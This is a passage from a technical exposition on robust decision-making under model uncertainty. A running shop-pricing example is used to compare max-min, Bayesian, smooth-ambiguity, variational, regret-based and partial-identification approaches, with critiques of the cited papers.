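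A better way to choose the weights, from Bayesian statistics, is to multiply each model's prior probability by the likelihood of the data under that model. With normal noise and a variance of 15, the shop's data are e<sup>−3</sup>, or about a twentieth, as likely under a line with an excess loss of 90 as under the nominal line. If the three lines start with equal prior probabilities, the nominal line gets a weight of 91% and the other two get 4.5% each.

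The shop still needs a prior, but that is a modest requirement here. Gilboa and Marinacci direct their sharpest criticism at economists who assume a prior over everything that could matter. Statisticians usually need one only for a fixed set of parameters, such as the level and slope of a line, and may have similar past problems to guide them. With a flat prior over all lines, averaging gives the nominal price again. But if similar products suggest a slope of −5, with a standard deviation of 1, combining this with the shop's data gives an average slope of −4.6 and a price of 11.4. This protects the shop from some of the optimism in its own data, provided the other products really are similar.

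### Letting the fit of each model count

Max-min uses training loss only to decide which models belong to the set. The steepest line therefore determines the price of 9 by itself, although the data are twenty times as likely under the nominal line. Gilboa and Marinacci report the complaint that the rule seems "almost paranoid", as if nature chose the probabilities to spite the decision-maker. The rule doesn't require a belief that the world is hostile, but it does evaluate each decision solely by the least favourable model in the set.

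It also gives no influence to a model just outside the set. With a tolerance of 89 instead of 90, the set of three lines would contain only the nominal line, and the max-min price would jump from 9 to 12.5. If the set contains every straight line within the tolerance, the decision changes smoothly as the tolerance changes, because another line with almost the same slope becomes the least favourable one. Jumps in the decision are therefore mainly a concern for finite sets, such as sets of decision trees.

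Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a rule between the worst case and the average. It assigns a probability μ to each model π, and ranks each action v by

$$V(v)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[u(v)]\big)\Big]$$

The inner expectation is the expected utility if one particular model is right, and the outer one averages over models. If the increasing function φ is a straight line, the rule is an ordinary average. If φ bends downwards, a shortfall under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. The weights μ represent the person's beliefs about the models, and φ represents how much the person dislikes not knowing which is right. The max-min set combines the beliefs and the dislike.

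A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e<sup>−κx</sup>/κ, where κ measures the aversion. If κ is 0.01, the shop values an even chance of expected revenue of 550 or 650 at about 588. The table shows the prices it would choose from the original list, with revenue as utility.

| Aversion κ | Price with equal weights | Price with weights based on fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 12.5 |
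| 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 9 |

When the weights are based on fit, the shop needs a stronger aversion before the outer lines change its price. As κ grows without limit, the rule approaches max-min over all models with a positive weight, regardless of the sizes of the weights.

Klibanoff and colleagues use the example of a manager who consults several experts to explain why someone who can supply the weights might still not simply average. The manager may guess that one of the experts has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust this guess much less than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and so treat it more cautiously. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave axioms for the rule and studied the case where the decision-maker believes that data can reveal the true distribution. The shop is in this position if it trusts its class of lines and can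 test more prices.

### Charging models for their misfit

The variational rule of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keeps the worst case but makes implausible distributions costly to use. It ranks each action v by

$$V(v)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathbb E_P[u(v)]+c(P)\big\}$$

where c(P) is the charge for using distribution P. Max-min is the special case in which the charge is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The rule also includes the multiplier preferences of the economists Hansen and Sargent, who were concerned that a reference model might be only an approximation. These make the charge proportional to a distribution's relative entropy from the reference model, and Strzalecki shows how to infer the size of the charge from a person's choices.

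For a set of predictive models, training loss can provide the charge. If the shop charges each line λ for every unit of excess loss, it ranks a price p by

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big\{p\,f(p)+\lambda\,(\mathcal E(f)-\beta)\big\}$$

This is the penalised form of the inner problem, written for revenue instead of cost. For straight lines with normal noise, it also matches Hansen and Sargent's penalty if the shop measures relative entropy over its past observations. A line's relative entropy from the nominal line is then its excess loss divided by twice the noise variance. For the two outer lines, this relative entropy is 3.

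With λ = 1, the steepest line's charge is 90. At a price of 12.5, that line predicts revenue of 456.25, and adding the charge gives a score of 546.25. At a price of 10, the charge raises the steepest line's figure to 630, so the score is the nominal line's 600, which is now the lowest. Among the original four prices, the shop chooses 9 if λ is below 0.4, 10 if it is between 0.4 and about 1.6, and 12.5 if it is higher.

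Cristian and colleagues objected that a fixed penalty allows different amounts of misfit for different actions. That is a fault if the aim is to approximate a fixed tolerance, but the variational rule is designed to allow it. The search can use a badly fitting model only if that model lowers revenue by more than its penalty, which happens more easily at prices far from the data.

The score also implies a guarantee. With λ = 1 and all straight lines allowed, the best price is about 10.4, with a score of 586. Whichever line is right, expected revenue at that price is at least 586 minus that line's excess loss. The guarantee weakens gradually as the true line fits the data less well, with no cutoff. Long and colleagues' robust satisficing has the same form, but the user fixes the target and minimises the rate at which the guarantee weakens, rather than fixing the rate and maximising the target.

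The shop has to choose λ instead of a tolerance. λ is harder to explain because it converts squared errors in sales into revenue, while a tolerance has a coverage probability. The shop could calculate the price for several values of λ to see whether the price changes much.

### Plans that change when information arrives

Another objection to max-min is that it can lead people to abandon their own plans. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, there are three possible events, A, B and C. A has a known probability of one third, and the remaining two thirds is split between B and C in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10.

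| Bet | Lowest expected prize |
|---|---|
| A | 3.33 |
| B | 0 |
| A or C | 3.33 |
| B or C | 6.67 |

A person using max-min prefers betting on A to betting on B, but prefers betting on "B or C" to betting on "A or C". This violates the sure-thing principle, because both choices come down to A against B if C doesn't happen. If the person learns that C hasn't happened and may switch bets before learning more, whether they switch depends on how they update their set of models.

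One of the two extreme methods Gilboa and Marinacci describe keeps every distribution and applies Bayes's rule to each. The probability of A then lies between one third and one, and the probability of B between zero and two thirds, so the person now prefers A. Someone who had chosen "B or C" would therefore switch from B to A. If the person foresees this, the original bet becomes in effect a bet on "A or C", which guarantees only 3.33 instead of 6.67.

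The other method keeps only the distributions that made the observed event most likely. In this example, they give C a probability of zero, so B has a probability of two thirds and the person prefers B. Someone who had chosen A would now switch. A method between the two doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the person keeps every distribution that gave the observed event at least a set fraction of the highest probability any of them gave it. A fraction below one half leads to A and a fraction above one half leads to B, so either way the person abandons one of the two plans.

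A set based on training loss is such an intermediate method. When new data arrive, the analyst recalculates the losses and drops the models that now fit too badly. This causes no trouble for a single decision, but it matters if the shop makes a commitment now, such as a large order, based on the price it expects to set later.

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider developed one remedy, a "rectangular" set that contains every combination of the possible probabilities for the first piece of information and those for what follows it. With such a set, max-min plans remain consistent, but the set can become much larger. In the example, it would have to allow probabilities for A from one ninth to one, even though the person knows that the probability is one third. Another remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and make it binding. A Bayesian who averages over models and updates the weights by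 Bayes's rule needs neither.

### Controlling regret for every size of set

Kurtz and van Parys look for a decision that works reasonably well without choosing a single tolerance. They focus on forecasts from neural networks and similar methods, which are often accurate but have error bounds too loose to use.

They first considered ordinary regret and found that minimising it can give a more optimistic decision than the nominal one. Their example is the location of a service hub, where each customer's cost is the square of the distance to the hub. The best location for a known distribution of customers is their average position, and the regret of any other location is its squared distance from that average. The regret rule therefore places the hub at the centre of all the average positions in the set, however far away the remotest customers might be. In their example, this location had a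 higher cost than the nominal location under the predicted distribution, and a higher worst-case cost for every size of set. The shop's regret price of 16.9 has the same fault, because under the nominal line it earns 549, while the nominal price earns 625.

Their alternative compares an action's worst case with the best worst case that anyone could achieve. Let G<sub>ε</sub>(v) be the highest cost of action v under any model in the set with tolerance ε. Its adversarial regret is

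$$A(v,\epsilon)=G_\epsilon(v)-\min_{v'}G_\epsilon(v')$$

Ordinary regret compares the action with the best action for each model, and so gives weight to models under which some other action would have done extremely well. Adversarial regret counts only the loss of protection. Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO) keeps this loss small for a whole range of tolerances at once:

$$\min_{v,\;\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(v,\epsilon)\le\alpha\,\phi(\epsilon)\;\;\text{for all }\epsilon\text{ in the range}$$

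If φ is constant, the chosen action's worst-case cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most a fixed amount, whichever tolerance in the range turns out to be right. If φ(ε) is the lowest worst-case cost, the excess is at most a fixed percentage of that cost. An increasing φ allows more adversarial regret for larger sets.

Suppose the shop considers every straight line and any tolerance from 0 to 90. The nominal price falls 82 short of the best guarantee at a tolerance of 90, and the max-min price of 9.35 falls 40 short at a tolerance of zero. With a constant φ, GARO chooses a price of about 10.6, which is never more than about 14 short at any tolerance in that range.

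The shop still has to choose the range of tolerances. If it extends the range to 280, the tolerance that allows for an unknown noise variance, the GARO price falls to about 10.0. The max-min price falls by about the same amount, from 9.35 to 8.75. With GARO, the shop doesn't have to commit to one tolerance, but the price is no less sensitive to the largest tolerance in the range. Kurtz and van Parys also warn that α may be large, in which case no action does well across the whole range.

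They also criticize robust satisficing. They prove that, under common convexity conditions, at least one of its solutions is also an ordinary robust solution for some size of set, so the target selects a tolerance indirectly. For example, with a target of 580, robust satisficing gave the shop a price of 9.15, which is also the max-min price for a tolerance of about 125.

In the hub example, the paper states that the GARO location has lower adversarial regret than every other location for every size of set. That can't be right, because the nominal location has zero regret when the set contains only the prediction, and each robust location has zero regret at the size it was designed for. GARO's advantage is that its maximum regret over the whole range of sizes is smaller.

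Kurtz and van Parys tested the methods on a purchasing problem with 50 items, in which the buyer had to reach a minimum total weight at the lowest cost. They combined five versions of the problem with five simulated data sets of 5,000 price records each, and used 80% of the records for training. With normally distributed prices, GARO balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods for most versions of φ. Robust satisficing came close but was sensitive to its target. The regret rule returned the nominal decision for small sets and did very badly for larger ones, although they could only approximate it using the training records. When items with high average prices varied less in price, some versions of GARO even had a lower average cost than the nominal decision.

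When prices occasionally became extreme, the result depended on φ. A constant φ gave nearly the best worst-case cost. Versions that allowed more regret for larger sets had nearly the best average cost, but a higher worst-case cost than most other methods. GARO took about six seconds with normally distributed prices, while most other methods took about one second or less.

Kurtz and van Parys also found that ordinary robust optimisation did best with sets so small that they contained none of the training records. They conclude that its guarantees are of no practical use at these sizes. They are right about the cost of a single purchase, but too harsh about the average cost over many. With 4,000 normally distributed training records, the estimated average prices are so accurate that most of the small sets they tried would almost certainly contain the true averages. A buyer who repeats the purchase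 often could therefore still rely on the guarantee for average cost.

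## What the protection costs and how to measure it

The premium is the predicted result a decision-maker gives up by taking the robust action. With a tolerance of 90, the shop charges 9.35 instead of 12.5. The nominal line predicts revenue of 585 at the lower price and 625 at the higher one, so the premium is about 40, or 6.4%. In return, guaranteed revenue rises by 82, from 448 at the nominal price to 530 at the robust price. With a tolerance of 58, the robust price is about 9.65, which guarantees 542 for a premium of 33.

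The shop can calculate both figures from its five observations. The change in the revenue it actually earns depends on the true demand curve.

| True demand | Revenue at 12.5 | Revenue at 9.35 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 − 3p | 681 | 598 | −83 |
| 100 − 4p | 625 | 585 | −40 |
| 108 − 5p | 569 | 573 | +4 |
| 121.62 − 6.86p | 448 | 537 | +89 |

The gain of 82 in the guarantee compares the worst line for one price with the worst line for another, so it does not forecast extra revenue. Like insurance, the robust price usually earns a little less than the nominal price but occasionally avoids a large loss. If the shop starts with a flat prior and the noise variance is 15, the robust price has a 23% chance of earning more than the nominal price, and it earns 40 less on average.

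The shop could measure the change directly by charging each price on 16 randomly chosen days. The estimated difference in daily revenue would have a standard error of about 15, small enough to detect a loss of 40 fairly reliably.

### Why a little protection is cheap

Let r(v) be the nominal model's prediction for action v. For linear models with squared error, the guaranteed value is r(v) − √ε s(v), where ε is the tolerance and the exposure s(v) is the furthest that the prediction of a model with an excess loss of 1 can fall below r(v). For other smooth models, the formula is approximately right when ε is small.

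Suppose r peaks at v̂, inside the range of possible actions, and let k = −r″(v̂) be the sharpness of the peak. Setting the derivative of the guaranteed value to zero gives, for small ε,

$$v_\epsilon\approx\hat v-\frac{\sqrt\epsilon\,s'(\hat v)}{k},\qquad \text{premium}\approx\frac k2\,(v_\epsilon-\hat v)^2=\frac{\epsilon\,s'(\hat v)^2}{2k}$$

The action moves a distance proportional to √ε. Near a smooth peak, the loss in predicted value, or premium, grows with the square of that distance and so in proportion to ε. The gap between the predicted and guaranteed values is √ε s(v), which grows with √ε.

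| Tolerance | Robust price | Premium | Gain in guaranteed revenue | Gap at the robust price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.30 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 11.89 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 10.88 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 34.9 |
| 90 | 9.35 | 39.7 | 82.3 | 54.8 |

At small tolerances, the premium and the gain in the guarantee are almost equal. At a tolerance of 90, the guarantee rises by about two units for each unit of premium. The approximation 1.73ε for the shop's premium is good at a tolerance of 0.1, but at 90 it gives 156, about four times the true figure. Exposure falls less steeply as the price approaches the data, so the shop has less reason to keep moving its price.

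Exposure falls faster than predicted revenue. Moving from the nominal price to 10.88 reduces the revenue that a line with an excess loss of 1 can take away from 18.6 to 11.0, a 41% reduction for a premium of 1.7%. This doesn't apply if the shop must choose from a short list of prices. The premium is then zero until the tolerance is large enough to change the choice, and then it jumps.

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) proves a similar result for sets of distributions. An adversary reweights the past cases and is penalized for moving away from equal weights, with a smaller penalty as a parameter δ increases. For small δ, robustness lowers the average reward on new data by order δ² and reduces the reward's variance by order δ. The adversary's divergence from equal weights grows with δ², so δ behaves like the square root of a tolerance,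 and the two results agree. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) derives the same link with variance and explains that the variance penalty offsets some of the optimism in the nominal estimate.

Gotoh and colleagues recommend considering both the mean and the variance when choosing δ. They resample the data, find the robust decision for several values of δ, score each decision on the original data and average over the resamples. In a portfolio of ten industries fitted to 50 months of returns, no amount of robustness raised average utility. A δ of 3 reduced the variance of utility by 42% and its average by 0.07%. Utility stays close to −1 for ordinary monthly returns, so even a small percentage change in it can matter. If returns are entered as fractions, losing 0.07% of utility is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 a year.

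Values of δ between 2 and 5 seemed reasonable for this portfolio. Uncertainty sets with the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to much larger values of 55, 58 and 63. In three later periods of 50 months, the portfolios chosen with these larger values had low variance but substantially lower average utility. Such sets are meant to contain the whole distribution of returns, which is more than is needed for a single decision.

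### When robustness raises the average result

With a flat prior over lines, the shop's expected revenue at every price equals the nominal line's prediction, so any robust price lowers average revenue by exactly the premium. The change can be different when the average is taken over repeated samples from one true line, as in the earlier case where true demand is 100 − 4p and the shop fits 92 − 3p in half of its samples and 108 − 5p in the other half.

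| Tolerance | Price after fitting 92 − 3p | Price after fitting 108 − 5p | Average true revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 603 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 610 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 586 |

The loss in revenue is four times the squared distance between the price charged and the best price of 12.5. A tolerance of 10 brings the two prices closer together, and the gain from correcting the very high one outweighs the loss from lowering the other. With a tolerance of 90, the prices are closer still, but both are too low. The result is different under the flat prior because it also includes the possibility of very flat demand, where a high price would bring in high revenue.

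Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, give general conditions under which a little robustness improves on sample average approximation (SAA), the rule that picks the decision with the best average reward on past data. They assume a smooth, concave reward and independent data. When the reward is quadratic in the decision, a little robustness raises the average reward on new data if it makes the decision vary less from sample to sample, and lowers that average if the decision varies more. In the second case, a little optimism would help instead, which means planning for a distribution slightly more favourable than the data.

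In the paper's example, a shop buys units at 9 and sells them at 10. Demand is usually a little over 250 but falls well below that one time in ten. The experiment used 5,000 simulated data sets of 30 observations each. No amount of robustness beat the nominal rule, which earned 189 on average, while a slightly optimistic rule earned 193. Robustness appears not to help because samples with several low-demand days already make the nominal order much too small, and pessimism shrinks it further. The figures can't be exactly right, because the best possible order, 250, earns only about 191 on average. The optimistic rule may still be better, but the reported margin probably includes simulation error.

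Even the best amount of robustness or optimism improves the average result only by order 1/n² for n observations, so the advantage shrinks quickly as data accumulate. The best amount is also hard to find. Resampling correctly indicated whether to be optimistic or pessimistic in 49% of trials with 15 observations, about the same as guessing, and in 88% with 30. Optimism also makes the decision more sensitive to errors in the model. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of robustness is lower sensitivity to such errors, and that it only occasionally improves the average as well.

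Larger improvements are possible when the nominal decision is systematically wrong. A familiar example is portfolio optimisation, which puts the most money into assets whose returns are overestimated from the data. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Michaud called this the "error maximization effect" in 1989. A model class that cannot represent the truth may cause a similar problem, and caution helps if it happens to push the decision in the right direction.

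### Simulated prices and assortments

In the pricing experiment of Cristian and colleagues, the effect was much larger than expected from 1/n². They simulated demand for one item as the sum of a quadratic function of 25 customer and market features, a term (1 − v)<sup>p</sup> that depends on the price v, and noise with a variance of 1. They trained each method on 2,000 past cases and compared the true average revenue from each method's prices in 100 new cases. The alternatives were a linear demand forecast, a neural network that predicted revenue directly, and a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical method for fitting curves).

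At zero tolerance, the robust method only matched the linear forecast and the neural network, but at the larger tolerances it beat every alternative by more than 30%. A weak baseline can't fully explain this, since the method also did far better than it had at zero tolerance. Random error in the fit also seems unlikely to explain it, given so many cases and so little noise. More probably, the nominal model had the wrong shape and its predictions for some prices were too optimistic, and the larger sets led the method to avoid those prices. If so, the result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the method would do for a shop whose model has roughly the right shape.

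They also varied the exponent p from 1 to 10. The largest tolerance they tried, 0.2, did best for exponents up to 6, but smaller tolerances did better at 8 and 10. The robust method beat the linear forecast throughout, and they conclude that it needs little tuning. That conclusion is fair if the aim is only to beat the forecast, but the best tolerance depended on the shape of demand, which they knew because they had generated it. A shop would have to choose a tolerance before seeing the results, so it should expect less than the gain of over 30% achieved at a favourable tolerance.

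In the assortment experiment, a shop divided limited storage space among five products, and the stock of each product affected demand for the others. The shop paid for every unit it stocked and for every unit of unmet demand. Cristian and colleagues tested each plan on 1,000 simulated demands and report that the robust method cost significantly less than forecasting average demand and then optimising. They show the results only as graphs.

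Robustness may not account for all of the saving. In a related comparison without it, the task-based method also beat a hypothetical forecaster that knew average demand exactly. Part of the saving therefore comes from handling non-linear costs correctly, which a shop could do with the tolerance set to zero. The benefit of robustness itself is the fall in costs as the tolerance rises from zero with everything else unchanged.

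### Coverage against regret

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *When Robustness Meets Conservativeness*, propose to measure both sides of the trade-off before choosing the size of a set. Their sets contain outcomes, as in conformal prediction. For each size, they use fresh cases to calculate how often the outcome falls outside the set and how much more the robust decision costs than the best decision in hindsight. They then raise each average slightly to allow for the next case. If B is the largest possible loss on one case and ℓ̄ the average over n cases, the estimate is

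$$\frac{n\,\bar\ell+B}{n+1}$$

If one of ten calibration outcomes falls outside the set, the estimated miss rate is 18% rather than 10%. If ten of 100 do, the estimate is 10.9%. On average over calibration samples, the estimate is at least as high as the true rate.

The experiments covered four synthetic problems: a linear programme, stocking, a portfolio and a shortest route. Three standard ways of choosing a 95% set led to high regret. The proposed method, with only ten calibration cases, came close to the best compromise between regret and misses under each of several weightings. The 95% rules did well only when the weighting ignored regret and counted only misses, which they were designed to limit.

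The stocking problem is simple enough to check by hand. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and the shop buys at 2 and sells at 3. If the set extends λ on either side of average demand, the robust order is 2 − λ.

| λ | Demand covered | Order | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.33 | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The set with the highest average profit excludes two thirds of all outcomes. A little pessimism about demand raises average profit here because an unsold unit costs 2 and a missed sale costs 1, so the shop should order less than average demand. A forecast of the full distribution would give the same order without a robust method. Using the 95% set gives up 21% of the achievable profit, which makes sense only if the shop badly needs to avoid unsold stock.

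The guarantee on the estimates applies to a size fixed in advance. When Zhou and Zhu choose the size with the lowest weighted estimate, they reintroduce the optimizer's curse, so that estimate can be too low. A shop with enough data could choose the size on one batch of cases and measure the regret of that size on another.

### A budget for how much can go wrong

Bertsimas and Sim (2001) gave the premium its best-known name in *The Price of Robustness*. They worried that older methods lose too much under the nominal data in exchange for protection, so they proposed a way to adjust how conservative the solution is. The decision-maker sets a budget of uncertainty, Γ, which limits how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. The adversary then picks the Γ quantities that would hurt the plan most.

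Suppose a chain expects to sell 60 units of each of 100 products, and each forecast can be wrong by up to 10 units. Full protection allows for every product selling 10 units too few, a total shortfall of 1,000. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability that the total shortfall exceeds 10Γ is at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

for n products. A budget of 24.5 brings this down to 5%, so the chain needs to allow for a shortfall of only 245. It gives up certainty in return for a reserve about a quarter the size.

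The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a single demand model produced all 100 forecasts and its slope is wrong, all of them may be too high at once, and a budget of 24.5 would give much less protection than the formula implies. A set of models handles this kind of shared error, because the adversary has to use the same model for every product. The chain could combine a set of models for shared error with a budget for the independent noise in each product's sales.

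### Causes of needless caution

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A loose bound on the tolerance | Resampling gives a much smaller tolerance than the formula | Use the resampled tolerance and check how far the decision moves |
| Separate intervals | No single model in the set predicts all the bad values at once | Make the adversary choose one model for the whole decision |
| Too rich a class | The least favourable model is absurd, such as demand that vanishes just above a tried price | Add a limit that experience supports, or collect data near the proposed action |

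A loose bound can do less harm to the decision than to the guarantee. If a formula gave the shop a tolerance of 900 instead of 90, the robust price would fall from 9.35 to about 8.36, the premium would rise from 40 to 69, and the guaranteed revenue would fall from 530 to 441. The price moves little because it is already near the shop's data, where all the lines are close together. An owner who sees the lower guarantee might wrongly abandon a sound product, even though the price is reasonable. A loose bound would do more harm if the familiar actions were all poor ones.

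Separate intervals for level and slope can make a decision too cautious, even when it depends on a single prediction. With a tolerance of 90, a shop that allowed for the largest error in level and the largest error in slope together would charge 8.55, with a premium of 62 and a guarantee of 512. But a line with both errors has an excess loss of 180, twice the tolerance, so the shop doesn't need to guard against it. Using the ellipse instead cuts the premium by about a third and raises the guarantee, without new assumptions.

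Caution that comes from a rich class of models is harder to reduce because it may be justified. If the shop rules out a sudden fall in demand only because including it weakens the guarantee, the guarantee may not hold when demand does fall.

### The range of costs across good models

Before paying for protection, a manager may want to know how much the choice of model matters. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2011), in *Machine Learning with Operational Costs*, calculate the range of operating costs across all models that fit well. For a clinic, they would fit a model of how long patients spend at each station and find the cheapest staffing plan for its predictions. They add the cost of that plan to the training loss, with a weight C:

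$$\min_f\Big[\mathcal E(f)\;\pm\;C\,\min_v c\big(v,f(v)\big)\Big]$$

The search favours models that imply low costs when the sign is plus and high costs when it is minus. As C increases from zero, the search finds cheaper or more expensive scenarios, each with the best-fitting model for that cost. The analyst stops increasing C when the models no longer fit acceptably. The clinic can then set aside enough money for the most expensive plausible scenario, or check whether any well-fitting model supports the budget its managers hope for.

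The range uses the best plan for each model, so it assumes that the clinic will learn which model is right before it commits. For the shop with a tolerance of 90, the best attainable revenue runs from 530, under the least favourable line, to about 1,450, under a line so flat that the best price is near 38. The lower end equals the max-min guarantee because revenue is linear in the line's coefficients and concave in price, which means the order in which the shop and the adversary move doesn't matter. Tulabandhula and Rudin also note that their method sometimes gives the same answer as robust optimisation.

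A wide range of best attainable revenue across the models matters for budgeting but need not affect the decision. Suppose the shop's models disagreed only about the number of customers, so that demand could be 10% above or below 100 − 4p at every price. The best attainable revenue would range from 562 to 688, but the best price would be 12.5 under every model. Conversely, two models might both predict a best revenue of 600, one at a price of 10 and the other at 15. The range would then have no width, even though choosing the wrong price could be costly.

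The shop can check whether model uncertainty should change its decision by comparing the guarantee of its nominal price with the best guarantee available. At the nominal price of 12.5, the lines in its set predict revenue between 448 and 802. At 9.35, the price with the best guarantee, they predict revenue between 530 and 640. Changing the price can therefore raise the guarantee by at most 82, from 448 to 530. If the gain were only 2 or 3, the shop could keep the nominal price and work on something else.

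## Deep uncertainty and truths outside the set

Every guarantee so far holds only if some model in the set is close enough to the truth. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for calculating them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses a broader term, deep uncertainty, for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible conditions are, or how to value the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, drawing on 2003 work by Robert Lempert and colleagues, adds decisions that people make over time while the system responds to them.

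A shop that trusts its class of straight lines is not deeply uncertain, because it can judge from its five sales which lines are more plausible, even though it doesn't know which one is right. It assumes that the class contains a model good enough for the decision, that past sales came from a market like the one it will face, and that the training loss can distinguish between models that recommend different prices.

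### When no model in the class is right

Suppose a rival sells a similar product for 11. Demand follows 100 − 4p up to that price, but drops to 20 units at any higher price. At a price of 12.5 the shop earns 250, although every model in its set with a tolerance of 90 predicted at least 448. This is misspecification, because no straight line describes this demand curve, and sales at prices between 6 and 10 show no sign of the drop.

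More data of the same kind make the false guarantee worse. If the shop trades at its five old prices for years, the set shrinks towards the line 100 − 4p and the revenue guaranteed at a price of 12.5 rises from 448 towards 625, while true revenue there is still 250. A tolerance of about 405 would have included in the set a line that predicts sales of 20 units at 12.5, but the shop could not have known to choose that figure. Each repetition of the data would also raise the tolerance needed by another 405.

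The max-min price of 9.35 happens to be safe because it is below the rival's price, and it earns 585. Staying near the data helps whenever the model class is wrong only far from the data, although no theorem about the set applies to this case.

### When the world has changed

The shop loses that protection if the rival opens after the shop has collected its data, and the rival charges 9. Demand at prices above 9 then falls to 20, so the shop earns 187 at a price of 9.35 instead of the 530 that the set guaranteed. This can happen even if the model class was adequate for the old market.

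The Colorado River is a real example. According to *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) by the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs the big dams, the river's natural flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet (maf) a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 maf from 2000 to 2024. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. Suppose annual flows are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 maf. The full record is long enough to give a narrow 95% interval for the average, about 13.9 to 15.3 maf, but that interval excludes the average since 2000, so it doesn't describe recent flows.

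An analyst can drop the older years. For some projections, the Bureau of Reclamation resamples only flows since 1988, because researchers found that warming in the late 1980s reduced the runoff from a given amount of rain and snow. On the same assumptions, the average for 1988 to 2024 is 13.0, plus or minus 1.3, which is nearly twice the margin for the full record. If the river keeps drying, the future average may fall outside both intervals.

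### When no amount of data can decide

Now suppose the shop has only ever charged 8, and knows that demand at that price is 68. Every demand line through that point fits the data equally well. If the shop knows from experience that the slope is between −7 and −1, the max-min price is 8.86, with a guarantee of 549. More years of sales at 8 would not change either figure.

Economists call this partial identification. Even unlimited data would narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. This is common in medicine. Suppose a hospital knows from long experience that 50% of its patients recover under the standard treatment. Its doctors have since chosen 40% of patients to receive a new treatment, and 80% of those recovered. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have responded to it. If everyone had taken the new treatment, the recovery rate could have been anything from 32% (none of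 the others recover) to 92% (all of them do). More records of the same kind would not narrow this 60-point range.

In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, Manski traces how gaps like this leave a decision-maker unsure which treatment rule is best. An analyst can close the gap by assuming, for example, that doctors chose patients at random, but then the answer is only as credible as the assumption. In the later *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), Manski adds that the popular alternative, studying natural experiments, often measures effects in people the policy won't affect. He prefers to report the range and choose by minimax regret.

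Under max-min, the hospital keeps the standard treatment, because the new treatment's worst possible recovery rate is 32%, against 50% for the standard one. Under the regret rule, the hospital also considers how much better the new treatment could be. Keeping the standard treatment could mean a recovery rate 42 points below what switching would achieve, while switching everyone could mean a rate 18 points below what keeping it would achieve. If the hospital gives the new treatment to a fraction s of patients, its regret is 42(1 − s) if the new treatment is as good as possible and 18s if it is as bad as possible. These are equal at s = 0.7, where the largest regret is 12.6 points. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* notes more generally that randomising the action can improve a minimax-regret decision when the data only partially identify the true state.

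By splitting patients, the hospital also soon learns how well the new treatment works for patients in general, provided it picks the 70% at random. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* proposes repeating the calculation for each new group of patients using what is known by then, and suggests that regulators could allow partial marketing of a drug while trials continue.

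The worst-case rule does badly here. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in its setting, maximin rules keep the status quo whatever the data show. A rule in that theorem is a complete plan, chosen before the data arrive, for how to respond to every possible result. Maximin rejects any plan that might adopt the new treatment because, in some state of the world, the treatment is harmful and that plan does worse than one that never adopts it. A max-min rule over a model set is less rigid, since it first discards models that the data contradict. If doctors had treated 90% of patients and 90% of those had recovered, the lowest possible recovery rate under treatment would be 81% and the hospital would switch. But a max-min rule can also get stuck, as when the shop allowed every possible demand curve and never left the prices it had tried.

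The hospital also cannot narrow its options by rejecting plainly inferior rules. A rule is admissible if no other does at least as well in every state and better in some. The same paper proves that every rule, "no matter how exotic", is admissible under partial identification.

### Models that would be hard to detect

In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent start from a single approximating model and surround it with others that need not belong to any particular class. The decision-maker wants a rule that works well for all the nearby models. Hansen and Sargent use detection-error probabilities to decide how far "nearby" extends.

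Suppose an analyst receives a new sample and picks whichever of two models, the approximating model or an alternative, makes it more likely. The analyst can wrongly pick the alternative when the approximating model is right, or the approximating model when the alternative is right. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* defines the overall error probability as the average of the probabilities of these two errors. It is 50% when the models make identical predictions and close to zero when the sample easily distinguishes them. The decision-maker sets a limit, say 10%, and guards against every alternative whose error probability is above it.

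With normal noise of known variance σ², the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where D is the sum of the squared gaps between the two models' predictions over the sample. If the shop imagines a new sample at its five old prices, D for any straight line is simply its excess loss. A tolerance of 90 then corresponds to a detection-error probability of 11%, and a tolerance of 10 to 34%. For straight lines, this is just another way to express the tolerance.

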